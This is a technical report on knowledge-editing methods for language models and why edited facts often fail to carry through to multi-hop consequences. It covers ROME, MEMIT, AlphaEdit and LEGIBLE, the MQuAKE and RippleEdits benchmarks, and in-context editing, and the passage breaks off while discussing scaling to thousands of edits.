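# Knowledge editing methods that carry new facts through to their consequences

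## Fact edits, their consequences and how propagation is measured

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. A language model learns most of its facts from text gathered before a cut-off date, and some of those facts later become outdated. Researchers have therefore built methods that insert one or more corrections with little computation. With most of these methods, the edited model states the new fact when asked for it, but it does much less well on questions that require the new fact as a step towards another answer.

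The running example is a recent change of government. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026, three days after replacing him as leader of the governing Labour Party (Los Angeles Times, *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade*, 2026). A model trained on older text will still name Starmer. Researchers write a stored fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), and a fact edit, which replaces the object, as (s, r, o → o*). Here the edit is (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham).

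A consequence of an edit is any other statement or answer that depends on the edited fact. If an edit changes the UK prime minister from Starmer, born in 1962, to Burnham, born in 1970, the right answer to "In what year was the UK prime minister born?" changes too, although nobody edited a birth year. The prime minister's party is also a consequence, but both men belong to Labour, so the answer stays the same. A question about the party is therefore a poor test, because a model would pass it even if the edit had no effect.

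The birth-year question is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it takes a chain of two or more facts, where the object of each fact is the subject of the next. The chain here runs from the United Kingdom to Burnham to 1970, and Burnham, the entity in the middle, is called the bridge. Propagation means that the edited model correctly answers questions about the consequences of the edited fact, as well as restating the fact itself. If the model answers "Who leads the British government?" with Burnham, the edit holds under a change of wording, but this does not count as propagation. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is how far the edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged. For example, the model should still give 1962 as Starmer's birth year and London as the capital.

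### How an edit changes a model

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The models discussed here have billions of weights. Gradient fine-tuning changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that makes some training text more probable. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed by freezing the original weight matrix W and training only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

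Several methods train a model to match a probability distribution instead of a fixed text. The mismatch is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]. It is zero when the distributions p and q agree and grows when q assigns little probability to outcomes likely under p. If p puts 0.9 on "1970" and 0.1 on "1962", and q swaps the two probabilities, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76.

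Direct weight editors take a shorter route and calculate the weight change for a fact by formula. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a matrix in one of the model's feed-forward layers as a lookup table. A key vector k*, computed from the subject, should retrieve a value vector v* from which the later layers produce the new object. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give the update as

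Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the subject now retrieves the new object. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a large sample of other text, and its inverse steers the change away from directions common among those keys. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) extends ROME to edit many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, a newer related method, adds a constraint meant to preserve the model's existing knowledge.

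None of these formulas contains anything about consequences. Four kinds of method try to supply what is missing:

- Answering from stored edits leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, either directly (in-context editing) or through a memory editor, a system that stores edits outside the model and retrieves them while it answers.
- Context distillation trains a model without a text in its prompt (the student) to predict as the model does with that text in its prompt (the teacher).
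- Learned editors use a hypernetwork, a network trained to produce weight changes for another network.
- Fine-tuning on generated implications has a model write out statements or question-answer pairs that follow from the new fact, and then trains on them.

### MQuAKE: chains of two to four facts

Comparing such methods requires questions whose right answers are known both before and after an edit. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that most later work uses. The researchers started from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, kept 37 common relations and the most heavily linked fifth of the entities, and sampled chains of two, three or four facts. They then discarded every chain containing a fact that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, failed to recall when asked for it alone. For each remaining chain, ChatGPT wrote three phrasings of a question that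 mentions only the first entity, so the solver must work out the rest of the chain.

In MQuAKE-CF, the counterfactual part of the benchmark, the edits are deliberately false. The builders replaced the object of one or more facts in a chain with another that occurs with the same relation, then followed the altered chain to its new end. They kept the case only if the final answer changed. One case concerns the headquarters of the company that employs the creator of the film WALL-E. The true chain runs through Andrew Stanton and Pixar to Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing, so the correct answer becomes Beijing. The edits don't include the fact that connects them, Watt's real employment at Glasgow, so the model has to supply it.

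MQuAKE-CF has 9,218 such instances. Most experiments use a subset of 3,000, which Zhong and colleagues corrected in September 2024 because some of its edits contradicted one another. A second part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 instances with real changes, found by comparing copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. One of them replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as head of the British government. These edits become less useful as tests over time, because models trained later may already have the new facts. For that reason, Zhong and colleagues did not test Vicuna-7B, a more recent model, on MQuAKE-T.

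MQuAKE scores models at three levels. Edit-wise success is the share of edited facts that the model states when asked directly. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of instances in which the model can state every fact in the chain when asked about each one separately. Multi-hop accuracy, the main measure, counts an instance as right if the model answers any one of the three phrasings correctly. This rule raises scores. If success on the three phrasings were independent, a model that got each right 20% of the time would score 49%. The inflation is smaller in practice because real phrasings overlap in difficulty, but a multi-hop score still overstates the chance that the model answers a single question correctly.

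The table below gives the corrected first results for direct weight editors. All figures are percentages for GPT-J, answering without written-out reasoning and with only one instance's edits applied at a time. The first three columns of figures are for counterfactual edits. MEND is an early hypernetwork that turns the fine-tuning gradient of an edited fact into a weight change.

| Method | Edits recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Multi-hop, counterfactual | Multi-hop, real changes |
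|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 34.3 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 0.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model recalled 96.2% of the edits but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Failed edits explain little of this gap, since the model could state every fact in the chain, old and new, in 91.3% of instances. They do partly explain the result in the fine-tuning row, where fewer than half the edits succeeded.

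The table compares two abilities. GPT-J chained its own facts in 40.5% of instances and newly written facts in 7.0%. Papers often describe this as a fall, but the two scores count different answers as correct. Before the edit, the model gets credit for the old answer (Emeryville), and afterwards only for the new one (Beijing). An editor that did nothing would score close to zero, even though the model would be as good as ever at the old answers. The unedited model also failed on six in ten chains, although the builders had selected chains in which it could recall every link. Some of what looks like a defect of editing is therefore an existing weakness at chaining facts.

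These results are from 2023 and use a model from 2021, but the pattern has held on newer models. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran the direct editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 27.0% of the MQuAKE-CF questions before editing. It scored 17.6% after editing with ROME, 11.5% with MEMIT and 10.1% with AlphaEdit. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found that AlphaEdit scored 10% to 19% on two-hop questions across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

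A single multi-hop score also mixes questions of very different difficulty. The edited fact may come early in the chain, as in a question about the prime minister's birth year, where Burnham is only a bridge to the answer. Or it may come last, as in "Who heads the government of the country where Big Ben stands?", where the answer is Burnham, the name the edit wrote in. He et al. separated the two cases for ROME on GPT-J, editing layer 5, and got 28.3% of two-hop questions right when the edited fact came first and 3.9% when it came second. Plain fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern. Shi measured 81% to 89% accuracy on questions whose answer was the newly written object, and about 30% on questions where that object was only the bridge.

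The mix of questions can decide which method looks better. In Shi's test set for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of the 300 two-hop questions had the written object as their answer. On the mixed sets, fine-tuning scored 67% to 71%, far above AlphaEdit. On bridge questions alone, AlphaEdit reached 46% to 53%, while fine-tuning stayed at 30%. Bridge questions are what matter to someone who wants a model to reason onwards from a new fact, but a standard MQuAKE score can almost completely hide the results on them.

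### RippleEdits: six kinds of test around one edit

An edit can also have consequences that don't involve a chain. For example, if Jack is Johnny's son, then Johnny is Jack's father. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that covers a wider range of consequences. Its standard example is an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The right-hand column below applies the same six tests to the prime minister example.

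| Test | Prince has a new sibling | The UK has a new prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | The office Burnham holds is prime minister |
| Compositionality I: one step beyond the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | The prime minister's birth year |
| Compositionality II: reaching the edit from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | The head of government where Big Ben stands |
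| Subject aliasing | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | The prime minister of Britain |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Does not apply: one holder at a time |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | The capital is still London |

In this report's terms, the first four rows test propagation and the last two test locality. Compositionality I consists of bridge questions, while the answer to a compositionality II question is the newly written object, so a model can pass some of the tests by copying the answer from the edit. A non-verbatim question asks about a consequence whose answer does not appear in the text of the edit, which makes it harder and more informative.

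The benchmark contains 4,000 edits in three subsets: 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts, and 1,000 facts about people and things whose Wikipedia pages get many views. For the random and popular facts, the builders made up a false new object of the right type. They wrote phrasing templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, and a program then generated 19 to 27 test questions per edit. In a manual check of 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

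Two filters are applied before scoring. An edit counts only if the model outputs the new fact afterwards, and a test question counts only if the model got the underlying facts right before the edit. For example, a question about the new sibling's profession is dropped if the model could not give that profession before the edit. The filters keep missing knowledge from being counted as failed propagation, but they also mean that each model is tested on a different set of questions. On the recent facts, 29% of the questions remained for GPT-2, while on the popular ones 87% remained for LLaMA, a newer model with 7 billion parameters. For each remaining question, the model generates up to 20 tokens, and the answer is correct if any accepted name for the target appears in them.

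Averaged over the six tests, the direct editors and MEND scored between 38% and 66%, and a baseline that placed the edit in the prompt did better. Subject aliasing, an easy test on which every method scored at least 86.8%, raises the editors' averages. On GPT-2, averaged over the three subsets, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and just under 38% on each kind of compositionality. MEND did better on logical generalisation (39.1%) and much worse on compositionality (17.0% and 13.6%).

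Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the old object in only 20.5% to 27% of these answers. The rest were evasions, such as calling the answer a mystery, or noise, meaning a wrong object or unrelated text. An edit that fails to propagate can still change the answer, which an accuracy score does not show.

RippleEdits tests only facts closely related to an edit. As Cohen and colleagues point out, it would not detect whether editing the capital of France changed the population of Poland. MQuAKE's three measures include no separate locality test, but papers that use it now tend to add one. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, reports locality beside single-hop and multi-hop accuracy. The choice of facts for that test matters a good deal. Shi took facts that the unedited model had answered correctly and sorted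 them into neighbours, which share the edited relation (for the prime minister, the heads of other governments), and facts with no such connection. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B kept 83% of the unconnected facts but only 42% of the neighbours, so testing only unconnected facts would have made fine-tuning look fairly safe. AlphaEdit kept 93% to 99% across both groups and all three models.

### The share of the prompt gain

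Raw accuracy on consequences depends both on how well the edit propagates and on whether the model has the other facts the question requires. A model that has never stored Burnham's year of birth cannot answer the birth-year question, however good the editor. MQuAKE therefore includes only chains that GPT-J can recall, but other models may not recall them. Before any editing, Vicuna-7B could state every fact in the chain in only 62.4% of instances. RippleEdits drops questions separately for each model, which has the drawback already described.

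Another solution is to ask how well the same model does when the new fact is simply in its prompt, and to use that as the yardstick:

share of the prompt gain = (score after the edit − score before) ÷ (score with the fact in the prompt − score before).

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, call the same ratio the consolidation rate. In an invented example, an unedited model gives the right new answer to 10% of questions about consequences. It scores 70% with the new fact in the prompt, and 40% after an edit with nothing in the prompt. The ratio is (40 − 10) ÷ (70 − 10), or 50%, which means the edit produced half the improvement that the prompt did. All three scores must be based on the new answers. GPT-J's 40.5% on MQuAKE before editing therefore cannot be used as the unedited score, because it is based on the old answers.

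In the example, the model misses 30% of the questions even with the fact in the prompt. Many of those misses will come from other facts the model never knew, and the measure excludes them when scoring the editor. This makes it easier to compare methods across models and question sets with very different raw scores. The measure can also show how far editing still falls short of prompting. Zhang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit captured about 23% of the prompt gain after 50 sequential factual edits to a 14-billion-parameter model. The model kept 96% of its original performance outside the edited facts, so weak propagation was a much bigger problem than damage.

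The ratio is misleading when the prompt helps little. Suppose the fact in the prompt raises accuracy only from 10% to 14%, and an edit raises it to 16%. The ratio is then 150%, although the edit gained only six points and the model is still wrong 84% of the time. Zhang and colleagues accept values above 100%, but warn that the ratio is reliable only where the prompt makes a substantial difference, and they wrote the prompts for each model and task by hand to make sure that it did. A careless prompt shrinks the denominator and makes any editor look good, so the ratio means little without the raw scores.

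The share also depends on the scale of the score. Some studies report perplexity instead of accuracy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose perplexity is 100 before the edit, 10 with the fact in the prompt and 32 after the edit. The share is 68 ÷ 90, or 76%, when computed on these numbers, but 49% when computed on their logarithms, which are the average negative log-probabilities. Perplexity exaggerates differences between poor scores, so an edit that only makes the right answer less improbable can get a high share while the model still gives the wrong answer.

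## Why a fact written into the weights often goes unused in a second step

An edited model can output every fact in a chain and still fail the question that combines them. Three proposed explanations are that the edit is in the wrong layers, that the old fact remains alongside the new one, and that the model has only learned to reproduce a sentence. Experiments from 2026 support a fourth, that training stores the new object as a word to output, in a form that the next lookup cannot use.

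### Silent answers and written-out reasoning

A model can answer a multi-hop question directly, or it can first write out the intermediate answers, which is called chain of thought. Writing them out puts the bridge entity in the text the model is working from. Once the model has written "The UK prime minister is Andy Burnham", it only has to recall Burnham's birth year, which the edit did not change.

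Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-J with and without chain of thought on the real-world changes in MQuAKE-T. Chain of thought raised accuracy from 16.0% to 38.2% after MEND edits, from 0.3% to 11.3% after ROME and from 0.3% to 4.8% after MEMIT. Part of the failure therefore comes from having to use the fact without writing out the steps. But the edited models still got most questions wrong, even though they could state every fact in at least 97.7% of the chains of facts behind the questions. Chain of thought also added 12.5 points to the unedited model's score, more than it added after ROME or MEMIT, so only the gain after MEND clearly exceeds the general benefit of reasoning in steps.

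*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes a cleaner test with invented facts. Each of its 693 chains linked a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city (Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing). For 450 chains, the training data contained both the single facts and the two-hop questions with answers. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and the two-hop questions were used as the test. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts and did well on the test with chain of thought, but scored at chance without it.

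An edit is an easier case, because usually only one of the two facts is new. Balesni and colleagues simulated this case by teaching Llama 3 8B invented links from fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asking who created that language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning, so it can combine a new fact with an old one, but not reliably.

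### Layer order

A transformer passes each token once through a fixed sequence of layers, 28 in GPT-J. At every layer the token has a hidden state, a vector that later layers read and modify. The layer-order account, associated with *Hopping Too Late* (2024), is based on the fact that this state moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

To answer the question about the prime minister's birth year, the model has to represent Burnham in the hidden state at "prime minister" early enough for a later layer to look up 1970. If an edit writes Burnham into layer 20 and the model stores his birth year around layer 10, Burnham appears too late for that lookup. The question about who governs the country where Big Ben stands can fail because the edit comes too early. The model first has to work out that the country is the United Kingdom, which may take until the middle layers. An edit in layer 5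 acts before the model has identified the country, so the deeper layers still supply Starmer.

Several interventions support this explanation. In *Hopping Too Late*, copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one gave the model extra layers to work with, and it then answered some questions it had failed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* that, at the last token of a two-hop question, signs of the bridge peak in layers 15 to 17 of GPT-J and signs of the answer peak in layers 21 to 24. PMET, another direct weight editor, changes shallow layers. It scored 64.3% when the edited fact came first in the chain and 2.9% when it came second.

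He and colleagues applied a single ROME edit at different layers of GPT-J. They tested it on 240 questions with the edited fact in the first hop and 359 with it in the second. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowered accuracy from 28.3% to 3.3% on the first-hop questions and raised it from 3.9% to 10.0% on the second-hop ones. The rise is small partly because edits in deep layers often fail when a question is reworded. When the model was asked directly for the new second-hop fact in rephrased questions, it answered correctly only 28.1% of the time with the edit at layer 20, compared with 79.7% at layer 5.

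Their remedy, redundant editing, writes the same fact into several layers. In the table, the accuracy columns show the percentage of two-hop questions answered correctly. Specificity is the percentage of neighbouring facts for which the model still prefers the true object, and fluency is an entropy score that falls as the text becomes more repetitive.

| Layers edited | Edit in first hop | Edit in second hop | Average | Specificity | Fluency |
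|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 60.8 | 515.4 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 | 461.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

The average rises by 15.5 points, and all of the gain comes from edits in the second hop. This gain may overstate how much chaining improved. Specificity was 17%, meaning the model preferred the new object for 83% of the neighbouring subjects. A model that answered "Burnham" to every question about a head of government would also pass the second-hop questions, without chaining facts.

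IFMET, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, is more selective. It edits shallow layers with an ordinary prompt ("The capital city of Spain is"), then deeper layers with a two-hop prompt that only implies the subject ("The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is"). On 3,000 MQuAKE instances, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 11.2% with PMET to 23.0% with IFMET without chain of thought, and from 17.0% to 31.0% with it. On a smaller subset, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET 28.4%. Using the ordinary prompt for the deep edit gave only 17.7%, and using the two-hop prompt on shallow layers gave 15.1%, so the method needs both the deeper edit and the two-hop prompt. The researchers built the two-hop prompts from the benchmark's own facts, which may have brought the edits closer to the test questions than they would be in practice.

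Layer order cannot be the whole explanation. If facts landed in random layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second in about half the pairs, and accuracy would be near 50%, but it is at chance. Balesni and colleagues also enforced this order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy on two-hop questions answered without written reasoning did not improve, though the staged training also weakened recall of the single facts.

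Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on unfamiliar biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them. Copying the hidden state of the question's subject from one layer to another raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the biomedical questions from 12.4% to 50.4%, above the 39.0% it reached with chain of thought. The 50.4% is an upper limit because the researchers chose the layers that worked best, but copying a state from an unrelated fact gave only 19.4%. The useful states came from early layers as well as late ones, so late arrival alone does not explain the failure. The middle layers were not getting the information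 in a usable form.

### Traces of the old fact

An edit can make the new object the most probable answer without removing the old one. He et al. found that the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases after editing. In the running example, the model might retain enough of the original answer, Starmer, to trigger the old chain and produce 1962.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, measured this residue by the old object's logit (the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities), in standard deviations above the average token's. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model gave more old answers and fewer correct ones to multi-hop questions in instances where the residue was higher. Their editor, KELE, therefore adds a penalty to ROME's search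 for the new value vector. The penalty lowers the old object's logit when it ranks near the top.

Averaged over three ways of prompting, KELE raised GPT-J's multi-hop accuracy from ROME's 14.6% to 24.0% and cut old answers from 18.4% to 13.0%. On GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, accuracy rose only from 10.3% to 12.0%. The GPT-J comparison is not fully controlled, since KELE edited layer 12 while ROME kept its published settings. GPT-J's accuracy also rose four points more than its old answers fell, so at least that much of the gain came from questions that ROME had got wrong in some other way. Stronger erasure further reduced old answers but did not produce more right ones. The old fact does interfere, but the model still gets most of the questions wrong after it is erased.

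### Facts learned as sentences

A model may also memorise the wording of a fact but be unable to retrieve the fact from a different prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) demonstrates an extreme case. A model pretrained on invented biographies predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered almost none about the other half. Varying the biographies during pretraining fixed much of this. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) shows theoretically that a model cannot retrieve some of its facts if fine-tuning covers too few of the phrasings through which it stored them.

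ROME has a similar problem because the key vector that triggers its update changes with the wording of the prompt. He et al. measured a cosine similarity of about 0.80 between the keys for an original and a rephrased prompt at layer 5, and about 0.50 at layer 25.

Training on varied wordings of a fact is probably necessary, but it does not make a model combine that fact with another without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues used 30 wordings per fact, and accuracy was still at chance. Shi trained models on each edit with six paraphrases, and they recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but answered about 30% of the bridge questions. Adding CaKE's practice questions, which an outside model writes for each edit, left that score between 27% and 34%.

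### A word to say and an entity to look up

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the model fails because the bridge has two roles. While the model learns "The UK prime minister is Andy Burnham", Burnham is an output, and training strengthens whatever makes his name more probable. To answer the birth-year question, the model has to use Burnham as the input to another lookup. The hidden state that helps it produce his name may be useless for that lookup.

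Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, saw how this can happen in an eight-layer transformer they trained from scratch. The model could use a fact as the second hop only if its training data included two-hop questions that used the fact that way. For facts it had seen only on their own, accuracy stayed near chance. When a question asks for such a fact alone, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers convert it into a word, so the upper layers never learn to look up the fact. Running the hidden states through the same layers a second time largely solved the problem. The need for such training questions may also explain why Balesni and colleagues had more success when the second fact came from pretraining, where ordinary text had probably used it in many combinations.

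Shi tested the idea directly on edited models. He replaced the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the bridge with the unedited model's state for the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. This raised accuracy on 213 bridge questions to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on how he had trained Qwen2.5-7B. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second lookup therefore still worked, but it had been receiving the wrong input. After plain fine-tuning, the bridge's state at layer 24 of 28 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions. In 25% to 56% of their wrong answers, the fine-tuned models gave the bridge itself, which is like answering "Andy Burnham" to a question about a year.

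His method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the fine-tuning loss,

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the edited model's hidden state at the end of a description such as "the prime minister of the United Kingdom", and e is the unedited model's hidden state at the same layer when it reads "This is about Andy Burnham". A second term keeps the states for three other countries from changing. After this edit, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the bridge questions correctly, compared with 30% after plain fine-tuning and 54% on the same chains with its original facts. It also kept 66% of neighbouring facts instead of 42%. When Shi used the new object's output embedding as the target, which makes the model more likely to say the name, accuracy fell to 22% or 23%.

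Other attempts to move the right state into place have had mixed results. Dai and colleagues trained the middle layers to match later ones and nearly doubled chaining accuracy on two small Qwen models. In Shi's tests, the same technique did worse than plain fine-tuning and preserved at most 16% of neighbouring facts. In a synthetic setting, Zhang and Chen passed the bridge back to the model as a token embedding, the form in which it receives words (*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, 2026). Two of their three variants reached almost perfect accuracy when training covered only the answers. When training covered every token, as in ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then declined.

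Layer order and the form of the bridge explain why direct editors and fine-tuning show opposite patterns. AlphaEdit writes into early layers, at the named subject, and moves the bridge towards the new entity in 68% of the layers that matter. It does fairly well on bridge questions but answers only 2% to 12% of questions in which the model has to infer the edited subject. Fine-tuning makes the new object easy for the model to output, which is enough when that object is the answer but helps little when it is the bridge.

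### What a successful method would have to do

If layer order is the obstacle, an editor has to make the new fact available to deep layers as well as early ones, without forcing it into unrelated answers. Even ordinary edits carry this risk. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five weight editors on GPT-J. The editors updated 62.5% of the related facts that should change but broke 64.7% of those that should not.

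If the second step fails because traces of the old fact remain, the editor has to remove the old entity from the internal state that the next lookup uses. Lowering that entity's score as an answer is not enough. If the step fails because the model has learned only one wording of the new fact, the training text has to word the fact in different ways, and it should include some that imply the subject without naming it.

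Under the account based on the bridge's two roles, an editing method can carry a fact through to its consequences in two ways. It can write the fact so that the model represents the bridge as it would when reading the name, or it can avoid the silent step, either by putting the bridge into the text or by training the model on the consequence itself. Training on consequences should help most with those the training text covers and much less with the rest.

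## Answering from stored edits: in-context editing and MeLLo

The simplest way to avoid the silent step is to write the new fact into the prompt, just before the question. This in-context editing works well when there are few edits and someone already knows which ones are relevant to the question. With thousands of edits, a program has to find the relevant ones, and for a multi-hop question it cannot do so from the wording alone. MeLLo (Memory-based Editing for Large Language Models), which Zhong and colleagues published together with MQuAKE, was an early attempt to solve this problem.

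### The new fact before the question

Cohen and colleagues used a one-sentence version of in-context editing as the baseline for RippleEdits. The prompt begins with "Imagine that", because a counterfactual may contradict what the model has stored, and then gives the new fact and the test question. In the running example, the prompt would be "Imagine that Andy Burnham would have been the head of government of the United Kingdom", followed by an unfinished sentence about the prime minister's year of birth.

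They ran this baseline on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion). They left it out for GPT-2 and GPT-J, where at most 20% of the edits in each subset were testable. They tested MEND and MEMIT only on those two models, so ROME is the only weight editor they compared with prompting on the same model. The table shows some of these comparisons as percentages of test questions answered correctly.

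| Model | Edited facts | Test | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Recent | Compositionality I | 47.8 | 74.8 |
| LLaMA | Random | Logical generalisation | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| LLaMA | Random | Relation specificity | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA | Popular | Logical generalisation | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| LLaMA | Popular | Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | Recent | Compositionality I | 54.3 | 29.0 |
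| GPT-NeoX | Random | Logical generalisation | 61.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | Popular | Compositionality I | 29.4 | 92.4 |
| GPT-NeoX | Popular | Relation specificity | 50.8 | 74.4 |

Over all tests and subsets, prompting beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. It also did better on locality (see the relation specificity rows).

MEND and MEMIT can be compared with in-context editing only across different models, which is much weaker evidence. On GPT-2, MEMIT averaged 35.3% and 39.1% on the two kinds of compositionality and 29.0% on logical generalisation, close to ROME's scores, while MEND did worse on the first two and better on the third. GPT-3 with the fact in its prompt averaged 89.8%, 82.2% and 44.4% on the same tests. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so the method cannot account for the whole difference. Size is probably not the main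 reason either, because the far smaller LLaMA matched or beat GPT-3 on the recent and popular facts.

Logical generalisation remained difficult. GPT-3 answered only 33.3% of these questions correctly for recent facts and 31.0% for popular ones. Such questions often need an inference that the prompt doesn't state. For example, changing who somebody's mother is also changes their siblings, aunts and uncles, but a sentence about the mother names none of them. GPT-3 also often evaded the question, doing so in 49% of a sample of 100 responses on this test, compared with 28% for LLaMA. GPT-NeoX also did badly on one kind of question about recent facts, scoring 29.0%, well below ROME, although it scored 92.4% on the same kind of question about popular facts.

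Prompting and weight editing tend to produce different kinds of wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues found that with the new fact in the prompt, 71% of LLaMA's wrong answers were evasions and 11% were the old answer. After a ROME edit, the shares were 45% and 20.5%. For most purposes an evasion does less harm than a confident wrong name, so the accuracy figures somewhat understate the advantage of prompting.

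### When the model ignores its prompt

Even with a new fact in its prompt, a model may still rely on the old one in its weights. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models multi-hop problems that require combining a counterfactual premise from the prompt with stored knowledge. The models generally struggled and often answered from stored knowledge alone. Simple fine-tuning did not reliably fix this, and it often damaged the stored knowledge that the problems also require.

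How serious this is depends heavily on the model. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 500 four-hop questions from Wikidata as of September 2025. They asked each model about every link separately, ten times per link, to find the facts it did not know. They then supplied exactly those facts, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning, and let the model write out its reasoning. The percentages below show how often the final answer was correct.

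| Model | No new facts | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning on the facts | MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 32.6 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 17.1 | 90.9 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 26.8 | 91.6 | 28.4 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8 | 93.7 | – | – |

With the new facts in the prompt, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters went from 17% to 91% accuracy, while a Llama model six times its size hardly improved. The Llama result also shows how expressing fine-tuning's gain as a share of the prompt's gain can mislead. Fine-tuning gained 2.6 points and the prompt 1.4, which gives a share of 186%, but both gains are smaller than the margin of error of about four points. For Qwen-3 8B, the share is 1.6 ÷ 64.8, or 2.5%. This ratio is meaningful because the prompt made the model right nine times in ten, while training on the same facts did almost nothing.

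A model can answer correctly without using the new fact, as with the question about the prime minister's party. Feng and colleagues therefore also used a stricter score, which requires a right answer and reasoning consistent with all four facts. With the facts in their prompts, Llama-3.2 11B got 13.1% on that score, GPT-4.1-mini 70.8% and Qwen-3 8B 77.7%.

### From one edit to thousands

One way to handle many edits is to put all of them in front of every question. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tried this on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with between 1 and 2,048 edits. On two benchmarks that mainly test recall of the edits, accuracy dropped sharply above 64 edits. This happened because the edits no longer fit into the context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), and the program cut off the rest.

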